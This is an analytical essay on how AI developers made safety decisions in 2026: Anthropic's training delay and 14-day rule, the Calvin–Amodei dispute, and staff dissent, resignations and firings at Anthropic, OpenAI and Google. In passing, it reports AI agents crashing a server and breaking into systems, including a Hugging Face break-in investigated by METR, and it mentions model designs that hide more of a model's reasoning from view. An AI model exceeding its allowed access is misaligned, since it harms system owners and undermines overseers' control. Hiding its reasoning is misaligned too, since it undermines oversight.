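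The September pause fits badly with another of Vaughan's findings, that people judge each new anomaly against the last one they accepted. In early July OpenAI's agents crashed a server, and the company resumed its evaluations three days later. In September it stopped for 11 days over what may have been a smaller problem. Its standard seems to have become stricter. But NASA also became stricter after Challenger, then slowly came to accept foam strikes, one of which destroyed Columbia. A better test will come when a deadline is close and there has been no public scandal for a year or two.

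### Six weeks and 14 days

Amodei's essay of 30 November describes several sacrifices, which some news reports conflated. Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, and limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei calling the last two measures "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment".

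An experimental rule keeps each new frontier model out of capabilities research for 14 days. Amodei sees it as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). He wants a law that would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days.

Amodei says that no security incident prompted the training delay, and Anthropic has used the time for security and alignment work. Mathur reports that Anthropic moved staff, including some senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. Anthropic also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. If the restricted clusters weren't ready in November, Anthropic might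 have had to wait for them anyway.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, estimated how much these measures would slow AI down. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median estimates:

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps to it as AI research speeds up | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
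| 60- to 90-day wait, if it applies to every improved model from January 2027 | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later |

Lifland's figure for the six-week training delay is much smaller. In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because only one large training run has to wait. Researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime, so the run should produce a better model when it starts. The 14-day rule has a larger effect because it would apply again to every new frontier model.

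This estimate supports Ruthenis's view more than anything else about the delay does. He expects developers to protect their progress towards more capable models, and if Lifland is right, Anthropic gave up very little of that progress. The six-week delay could still cost Anthropic revenue if a rival uses the time to win customers. The estimate also doesn't measure any improvement in security and alignment, which was Anthropic's stated purpose for the delay.

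Investors didn't seem to mind. According to WSOC-TV, Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% at $106.45 on the day of the announcement, making each founder about $3.5 billion richer on paper. Index funds' buying that day may explain part of the rise. Anthropic had decided on the delay before its October filing, when nobody there could have known that the shares would go up, and nervous investors might have reacted badly to the news.

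The complaint that outsiders can't verify the delay is more serious. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. The blog accepts that the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It also notes that Anthropic kept releasing the products that bring in money. Claude Opus 5.5 went on sale in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out ten days before the listing.

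Checking the 14-day rule would be harder still, because safety research is exempt and Anthropic decides which research qualifies. An experiment that makes a model follow instructions better could easily be classified either way. METR already has staff inside Anthropic with nearly an employee's access. They could examine a sample of the projects that used a new model in its first two weeks, but Amodei hasn't promised that anyone will.

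The new 14-day rule is slight evidence against taking Anthropic's filing at face value. Zvi had read the filing as saying that, apart from admitting evaluators, the company would slow down only if the whole industry did, but a month later it adopted the rule on its own. Amodei has also said that he will postpone training again if he isn't satisfied by January. That would be a harder choice than the first delay, since Anthropic would by then have used up half of a three-month lead.

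### The Calvin and Amodei lists

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety laws, and Amodei argued in public about what kind of company Anthropic is. Someone had just leaked a bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress. Calvin listed nine things that made him doubt the company, and Amodei answered with a list of costly things it had done for safety in the past year. Zvi's summary of Amodei's list also has nine items. Sorted by subject, the two lists look like this:

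| Subject | Calvin's evidence | Amodei's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Building and selling models | A team designing its own chips; $500 billion in computing deals; Claude leading 26% of AI development tasks; heavy spending of computing power to speed up AI research | Holding back Mythos; limits on military use; refusing sales to companies under Chinese control |
| Safeguards | Dropping the promise to pause; a second, weaker safety framework with nothing binding on internal use | Very strict biology filters |
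| Laws and politics | The leaked bill; a comment that "you can't do safety from second place" | Support for California's SB 53 and other state laws; a June essay asking for government power to block releases; support for chip export controls |
| Openness | A letter to Congress that blamed Claude's break-ins on a misconfiguration | Long public reports on risks |
| Wealth | None | Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund |

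Amodei called Calvin's first four items ordinary business and said they predated his call for a slowdown. He defended the changes to the safety frameworks as necessary flexibility. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the comment and the bill better.

Amodei and Calvin each chose evidence to support a conclusion, and Amodei acknowledged this about his own list. He was collecting things that helped safety and cost the company money, so a safeguard that Anthropic had dropped to save money could not appear on it. Calvin had no reason to include the Pentagon dispute. Both lists may be accurate and still be poor samples of what Anthropic does.

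The items also overlap, so comparing the two totals of nine would mean very little. Calvin's chip team, computing deals and research spending are all parts of one decision to grow fast. Amodei's positions on chip exports and on sales to Chinese companies both come from his belief that authoritarian states must not get ahead.

Calvin's first four items are good reasons to worry about the speed of AI development, but they don't help us choose between the three accounts, because all three would lead us to expect them. For example, Amodei has said for years that Anthropic can best influence other developers from the front of the field, so a humanist would expect him to buy a great many chips, as would anyone who believes in emergent institutions or competitive pressure.

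Several items on Amodei's list have a similar weakness, because a company that cared only about power might have done the same. Export controls, for example, slow down Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Amodei says that supporting them has caused problems with business partners the company depends on, but he doesn't say how serious those problems are. Zvi accepts that Anthropic gave up a good deal by doing the things on the list, but adds that in several cases other legitimate considerations had forced the company to act as it did.

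Anthropic's record on legislation is the clearest example of how badly either list would mislead on its own. Amodei deserves credit for SB 53, which Anthropic supported when that was politically risky. But critics cited by Tech Trenches say the leaked bill would have overridden parts of that law. The bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to stop a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Within a week of Politico's first report on the bill, one of Anthropic's policy leads said the company would change the wording on state laws. By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that states should be free to go further than Congress in most areas.

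People who distrust AI developers remember different cases of a developer giving something up for safety. Ruthenis could think only of the Pentagon dispute. One of his readers, who believed that AI companies break every expensive safety promise when the time comes to keep it, thought of Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind because Google had promised him an ethics board. Neither mentioned Anthropic's biology filters, which the company had by then kept for months to the detriment of its customers.

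The filters, the Mythos restriction and the limits on military use are the items on Amodei's list that are hardest to explain as pursuit of power. All of them restrict who can use a finished model or what they can do with it. Nothing on the list delayed the training of Anthropic's next model. This suggests a narrower version of Ruthenis's claim, that a developer will give up sales for safety but not progress towards more capable models. The training delay, which Amodei announced a month after his exchange with Calvin, is the first exception at Anthropic, and Lifland estimates that it is very small.

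Testing the narrower claim would require a list of models that weren't selected to support an argument. Developers could provide one by publishing, for every frontier model, the planned and actual start dates of training, the date the model was finished, the date safety staff first asked for more time, and the date it went on sale. The list would then include models released on schedule over somebody's objection, as well as Mythos.

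## Dissent and persuasion from inside

Safety staff who ask for more time and don't get it can keep arguing or resign. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called these responses *voice* and *exit*. Voice covers any attempt to change an organisation from within, from a private conversation with a manager to a public petition. Managers listen more to people who could leave, so the threat of exit strengthens voice, as it did in 2023 when OpenAI's staff threatened to resign and got Sam Altman reinstated as chief executive. Resignations often weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, and those who remain complain less.

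The humanist account predicts that voice will change decisions, and that a resignation may too if it persuades someone with power. The emergent-institution account predicts that dissenters will leave and the company will carry on as before. If Hirschman was right about who leaves first, both could happen at the same company, one after the other.

### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. The next spring about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking their chief executive to cancel the work, and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published its list of banned uses of AI.

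Several things helped the protesters. They wanted Google to end one specific contract, which it could easily do and they could easily check. The contract was also small. Google's head of cloud computing told staff it was worth only $9 million, although leaked emails showed salespeople hoping for as much as $250 million a year. Google was also competing hard for AI researchers, many of whom disliked military work.

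Google's ban on weapons work lasted more than six years, and the invented scorecard required only one. But Google removed the ban in 2025, and the Pentagon had never stopped Maven. Palantir, a software company that works closely with the military, took over much of the project. Google is now one of the suppliers replacing Anthropic at the Pentagon.

Google also became less tolerant of protest. In April 2024 it fired about 50 people, by the protesters' count, after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Sit-ins disrupt work more than the 2018 letter did, so the two cases aren't strictly comparable. Still, Google's response in 2018 was a poor basis for predicting how it would treat its next big staff revolt.

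### The promise that OpenAI's staff added

William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, describes a quieter success from late 2023, when the company was drafting its first safety framework. The draft defined a "Critical" level of risk, which would apply, for example, to a model that could do AI research entirely by itself. It didn't say whether OpenAI would release such a model. One senior executive asked, in effect, whether people couldn't imagine wanting to release one.

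Saunders and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should promise not to release any model at the top two risk levels until it had reduced the risk. OpenAI made the promise, so staff had changed a written rule by arguing about it. The chief executive kept the final say on whether a model was safe enough, which still bothered Saunders.

Many of those who had spoken up, perhaps all, later left. Few of them were probably still there to object in April 2025, when OpenAI changed its policy to let itself relax its safeguards if a rival was careless. Their absence may not have mattered, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind made similar changes within the same six months.

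OpenAI also made it expensive for employees to criticise the company after leaving. Departing employees had to sign agreements under which they could lose vested shares, sometimes worth millions of dollars, if they did so. Saunders had planned to leave quietly, but the agreement destroyed his trust. OpenAI backed down only after the agreements became public and people inside and outside the company protested.

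### Two resignations from Anthropic

In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who worked on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that "the world is in peril". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that about a million people saw the warning. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause that same month, and nobody has identified a decision that the company changed because of him.

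On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, resigned in seven posts. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of racing to build AI that improves itself and of "gambling with our lives". He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, so he had been making models more capable rather than checking them. Five days later the first post had 169 million views, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

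Coxon thought Anthropic's safety work was real but too weak for the pressure on it, and that private companies shouldn't be deciding alone whether to build such systems. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he didn't call the work a sham, though many readers took him to mean that. He told Axios' *Scoop* that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He added that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead.

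This is the competitive-pressure account from someone who had worked at two of the companies. It is also a prediction that outsiders could check by seeing whether Anthropic skips more safety steps as its lead shrinks. Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before his shares would have vested, so he had no stake in its valuation, though he still held shares in OpenAI.

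Within a day, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one. Another safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Benton had left Anthropic about two weeks earlier, as he explains in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), though news reports described him as an employee.

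Hubinger's post is evidence that a senior employee at Anthropic can say alarming things in public and keep his job. It isn't strong evidence that Anthropic tolerates dissent, because his chief executive said much the same about the danger that week. A stricter test would be how Anthropic treated an employee who publicly opposed the release of a particular model a few days before it was due.

### From Coxon's posts to Amodei's essay

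Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It's tempting to conclude that the resignation produced the essay, but much had happened before it:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | Anthropic offers to slow down if every rival does too |
| July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in. More than 1,100 employees of AI developers ask the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development |
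| 15 August | Amodei, accused of scaring the public, replies that he has given risks and benefits about equal weight |
| 26 August | METR publishes its investigation of the break-in |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 9–11 September | Staff at several developers press executives for a pause. In a staff meeting that week, Altman says OpenAI would slow down alongside its rivals |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay; Altman, Musk and Hassabis back it |
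| 13 September | Amodei says on CNN that he agrees with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" |

Coxon had little visible influence on the content of Amodei's essay. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) notes that Amodei never names him. Amodei dates his change of mind to "the last few months", so it began before Coxon resigned. Altman, quoted in TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks". Huamani's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said shortly before the resignation that it would "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

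Even the essay's title has an earlier source. Staff knew their July letter as the "pacing the frontier" petition, and Amodei links those words to a website of the same name. The letter is therefore more likely than the resignation to be a case of staff shaping his thinking. But Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed it, so some of the people whom staff might have wanted to persuade already agreed.

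The timing is harder to attribute to coincidence. If Amodei had planned to publish within 90 days of METR's report, with every day equally likely, the chance of his publishing on one of the four days after Coxon's posts would be about 4%. If he had planned to publish within 30 days, it would be about 13%. Coxon probably affected when the essay came out and may have made it blunter. Knowing when Amodei began drafting it would resolve much of the uncertainty, but he hasn't said.

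Coxon most likely had that effect through public pressure. Senators from both parties responded within about two days, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Sharma had given a similar warning from the same company seven months earlier, to about a hundredth of the audience, so the argument alone can't explain the difference. Lichtenberg credits timing, since most Americans had turned against local data centres in the meantime. He also cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who describe how repetition can make a claim seem more plausible, whether or not it is true. paddo gives more weight to the colleagues who confirmed what Coxon said.

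Coxon mostly failed to persuade Amodei of a remedy, if that was his aim. He had written that the danger might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". The only step Amodei promised to take without waiting for others was letting in outside evaluators. Anthropic did delay one training run by six weeks that November, as Lotz reported, but this fell far short of a ban.

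Companies also had reasons not to go further. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that they feared agreeing among themselves to pause would break competition law, and Chinese developers had competitive models. On 14 September Trump called warnings about AI "hoaxes", according to The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*.

The most influential employee that month may have been Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the break-in. Coxon called METR's report "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment", and Amodei cites it when describing the event that helped to convince him. Korbak had supplied outsiders with evidence instead of giving his bosses another argument, and the evidence reached the head of a rival company. OpenAI fired Korbak less than three weeks after Amodei's essay.

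### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 1 October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all of whom had been pressing the company on safety. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper on the value of reading a model's written reasoning, and over the summer they objected to new designs that would make less of that reasoning visible. Balesni wrote a proposal for companies to avoid such designs and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. Korbak had also complained internally that METR wouldn't get enough access, and Wang had signed the July letter.

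On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that hid more of its reasoning. OpenAI investigated the leak. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that security staff asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who was helping METR. About a week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them.

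OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), its research leaders added that the breach of trust went "beyond what's outlined in the letter" the researchers had published. They also said the company has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman said the company hadn't approved the use of the messaging app Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason it parted ways with them. OpenAI has not published its evidence.

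The researchers deny leaking anything, and so does Greenblatt. The researchers say they never received a written explanation. Korbak says a manager told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied in a post that "talking to METR was my job" (quoted in The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing his proposal. Wang says the company accused her of repeatedly reading an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that she then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

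Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence it can't legally publish, and a company that thinks somebody has leaked its most valuable designs will investigate, no matter who runs it. But OpenAI's history gives some reason for suspicion. In April 2024 it fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak that he disputed, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

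The dismissals could fit the emergent-institution account even if nobody meant to silence a critic. Staff who work with outside evaluators have the most contact with outsiders, so a search for leaks will reach them first. A company taking ordinary steps to protect its secrets could therefore lose its best links to its auditors without any manager wanting that. Balesni, quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, said part of him hoped it was just a badly run investigation, "mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

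The three safety researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise about outside evaluators, to keep its models' reasoning readable and to let safety staff talk openly with outsiders. OpenAI said it strongly agreed. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi writes that OpenAI would have said this whatever it intended, and that only actions that required a real sacrifice could now reassure its staff. OpenAI fired the three but still did part of what they wanted. In November it signed agreements with evaluators, though on narrower terms than Altman had promised.

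Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. If he is right, the dismissals will affect many decisions that have nothing to do with Astra. Records of how OpenAI has treated people who broke the same rules but had never criticised it would help to judge the dismissals, as would records of whether its staff report fewer problems to evaluators than they did before October.

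### Do safety staff leave faster?

Developers don't publish the personnel records needed to answer this question, so journalists list well-known people who have left or changed jobs. For example, Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that OpenAI's catastrophic risk team lost two heads in less than a year. One moved to work on AI reasoning and the other to healthcare. Such lists don't compare these people with other staff.

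Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune that August that the staff working on the safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 within the year. He thought people were giving up one by one. The investment firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that OpenAI kept 67% of its employees for at least two years. By these rough figures, the safety group lost people much faster than the company as a whole. But Kokotajlo was a critic counting from memory, and some of those people may have taken other jobs at OpenAI, which had just dissolved its Superalignment team.

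SignalFire put Anthropic's retention rate at 80%, the highest among the leading developers. Safety-minded people therefore don't seem to be leaving every developer quickly. They may be leaving some companies and gathering at others, which would widen the differences between developers while making each one more uniform.

An outsider could get better data by following the people who signed the July letter under their own names and comparing them with colleagues in similar jobs who didn't. Wang said that 1,386 people, herself included, had signed by the autumn, and guessed that this was 8–10% of all staff at the leading developers. If 15% of staff normally leave in a year, about 208 of the signers would be expected to go. If 25% of them left instead, that would be about 347 people, and chance could hardly explain a gap that large. Signing is only a rough measure of dissent, because senior leaders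 signed too, but this comparison would still be far better evidence than a list of famous names.

### Leave or stay?

In October, Yoshua Bengio (2026), a computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible, urged safety-minded staff in Transformer to leave the leading developers. He granted that they have information and resources that outsiders lack, but he thought safety work inside the companies wasn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with their aim of releasing the next model. Chief executives face pressure from shareholders, profit and each other. As a warning, he said that for years he himself had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved.

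Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, made the opposite choice in late 2025 and joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character. He was hardly more optimistic than Bengio, putting the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and he thought that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. But a leading developer can do things that outsiders can't, such as setting an example in how it tests for danger or providing credible evidence of what its models can do. He thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do these things and that its existence was probably good on balance.

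Carlsmith also argued that one person's work can be worth doing even at a company that does more harm than good, so he didn't need to be sure of Anthropic's overall effect. He addressed several objections through practical arrangements rather than arguing against them. He agreed with Anthropic that he could write freely about anything except his work there, as long as he made clear he spoke only for himself, and he planned to manage his finances so that he could afford to quit. He mostly conceded the objection that Anthropic already employs too many of the field's safety researchers.

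Their advice differs because they disagree about what drives decisions. Carlsmith expects the person who does a job to affect how it turns out, which is the humanist account. Bengio expects the race and the company's priorities to absorb whatever safety staff contribute, so he thinks those staff could do more good elsewhere. He isn't consistent about this, since he also insists that chief executives have a choice and blames them for acting as if they didn't. If they have a choice, an adviser who stays might help them make it. Bengio also has an interest in where safety researchers work, because he runs LawZero, a nonprofit that is looking for researchers to build safer AI.

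Carlsmith comes close to Bengio on the largest decision, whether to stop. He thinks Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race on its own, and wishes he were more confident that it would, "despite all the commercial and institutional momentum to the contrary". One could reasonably accept the humanist account for decisions such as how Claude should behave and the other accounts for whether to stop. Someone who believes that should stay at the company only if the smaller decisions matter enough.

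The right advice probably also depends on the job. The company may slow down slightly when a pretraining researcher like Coxon leaves, but if a tester leaves, it may go just as fast with fewer checks. Bengio addresses people who put safety first, many of whom do work like the tester's. His advice is strongest if their presence mainly makes the company look responsible, and weakest if their colleagues would miss real dangers without them.

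People who leave a developer can still have influence. Benton thinks competition makes every developer spend too little on safety, but he went to METR to help check developers from outside. Others are organising the employees who stay. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Coxon resigned, and asked people who kept their jobs to think about "how to use your leverage in staying". Both approaches are meant to give employees some power that doesn't depend on persuading their own boss.

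Hirschman described why people in this position find it hard to leave. Unlike a customer who gives up on a bad car, an official who resigns from a reckless government can still die in its wars. The more dangerous the government becomes, the stronger the argument for keeping a sensible person inside, so the official never finds the right moment to go. Coxon saw something like this among his colleagues, who had accepted that the race would happen and tried to make their own part of it as safe as they could.

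Saunders suggests deciding in advance what would count as a reason to leave. His warning signs include having information withheld, losing access to the people with power, and seeing bad decisions go uncorrected. An employee who writes such a list on joining and shows it to a friend outside the company will find it harder to explain the signs away if they appear.
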